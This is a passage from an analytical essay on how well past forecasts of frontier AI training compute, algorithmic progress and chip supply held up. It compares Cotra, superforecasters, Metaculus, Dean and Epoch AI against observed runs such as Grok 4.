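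Multiplying Cotra's original spending and price figures gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025, close to the 5 × 10²⁶ estimated for Grok 4. The match was partly luck, because her spending figure was too high and her price figure too pessimistic, and these errors offset each other. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, not far below the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B.

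The forecasts disagree more about how fast the largest run will grow from there. Cotra had both spending and FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, so the largest run would grow 1.7-fold a year. The superforecasters' answers for 2050 imply doubling times of 8.4 years for spending and 4.1 years for FLOP per dollar, or growth of 1.3-fold a year. Their largest run at the end of 2050 would use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even threefold yearly growth from 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026 would pass that in 2029. These growth rates are averages over decades, so they could still prove right if there were a long stagnation, but it would have to start very soon.

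Both groups also expected slower algorithmic progress than researchers have since measured. Cotra expected the requirement to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. The superforecasters' answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years, though they were forecasting only image classification. The long-run estimate for language models is a halving time of about eight months. Over five years, Cotra's rates would reduce the requirement three- to sixfold, while threefold yearly progress would reduce it about 240-fold.

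Errors in these inputs changed the dates a lot. With the superforecasters' medians, Cotra's model gave a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, compared with her own 2050. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave 2065 instead of 2036, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly. The superforecasters' own view of when transformative AI would arrive was much later than either model's date.

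### Forecasts of the record itself

Metaculus has also asked directly about the largest run, in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), which covered several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For one date, the median of 43 forecasters was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, and the outcome was 13,500, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This was a good forecast, as the outcome fell well inside their middle half of 7,700 to 37,000.

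The questions for two other dates resolved at 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the two dates still unresolved on Metaculus, the median forecasts were 5.2 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP when forecasting closed in March 2025. The first median is almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released four months later. The second looks low, because all the questions were due to resolve by the end of 2030, and Epoch AI thinks a run more than 30 times as large, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, will probably be feasible by then.

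Professional forecasters did worse over a few years. In 2022, Metaculus asked roughly 20 of its forecasters, all in the top 2% by accuracy, to predict trends over the next century. They expected training compute to double about every ten months for at least the next few years. Google's Minerva, a mathematics model that was then among the largest, had used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling that every ten months from mid-2022 gives 3.4 × 10²⁵ by July 2025, a fifteenth of Grok 4's compute. The forecasters also expected growth eventually to fall to the rate at which chips become cheaper, possibly starting between 2025 and 2040, which is still plausible.

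Forecasters chosen for their accuracy were off by more than one order of magnitude over three years, so narrow ranges are risky. OpenAI's 2018 trend was off by a factor of 4,000 in the other direction after about five years. The illustration's 80% range extends 2.7 orders of magnitude on either side. That doesn't look excessively wide, because the range has to cover both a longer period and an unknown requirement.

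Hardware forecasts have been more accurate so far. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many chips would be available in *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. He used the supply of wafers, packaging and memory to estimate that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Later estimates put the number at about 20 million. He also expected the leading AI company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, from about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.6 million a year later. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

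This was an easy test, since Dean published in April 2025 and companies had already announced much of that year's spending. His 2026 spending forecast of $600 billion was too low, as actual investment approached $1 trillion. The harder test is his forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, with 15 to 20 million used by the leading company. He expected research experiments to take 35% of that company's compute and generating training data another 20%. So even if he is right about the number of chips, we would still not know how many the largest run uses.

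Counts of large models are hard to check for the same reason as the record itself. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated from its data that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases turned out to be below that level, which makes 30 look too high, but outsiders can't count the models whose compute nobody has disclosed or estimated. Metaculus annulled a 2024 question about a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025, a month before Grok 3's release, when the forecast stood at 90%.

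The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets the next threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The question opened in September 2025 with Grok 4 as its baseline, so training compute only has to double in just under two years for the answer to be yes. Fivefold yearly growth would have reached the threshold by December 2025, but a year later nobody had documented such a run. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run could pass it if Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is right, but Anthropic would have to start in January and publish the model by 31 May.

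The organisers will accept a developer's statement or, failing that, an estimate from Epoch AI with any confidence grade. A speculative estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁷ would count, but a larger run would not if the developer kept it secret and Epoch AI declined to estimate it. Forecasters on this question therefore have to predict what will be disclosed as well as how much compute will be used.
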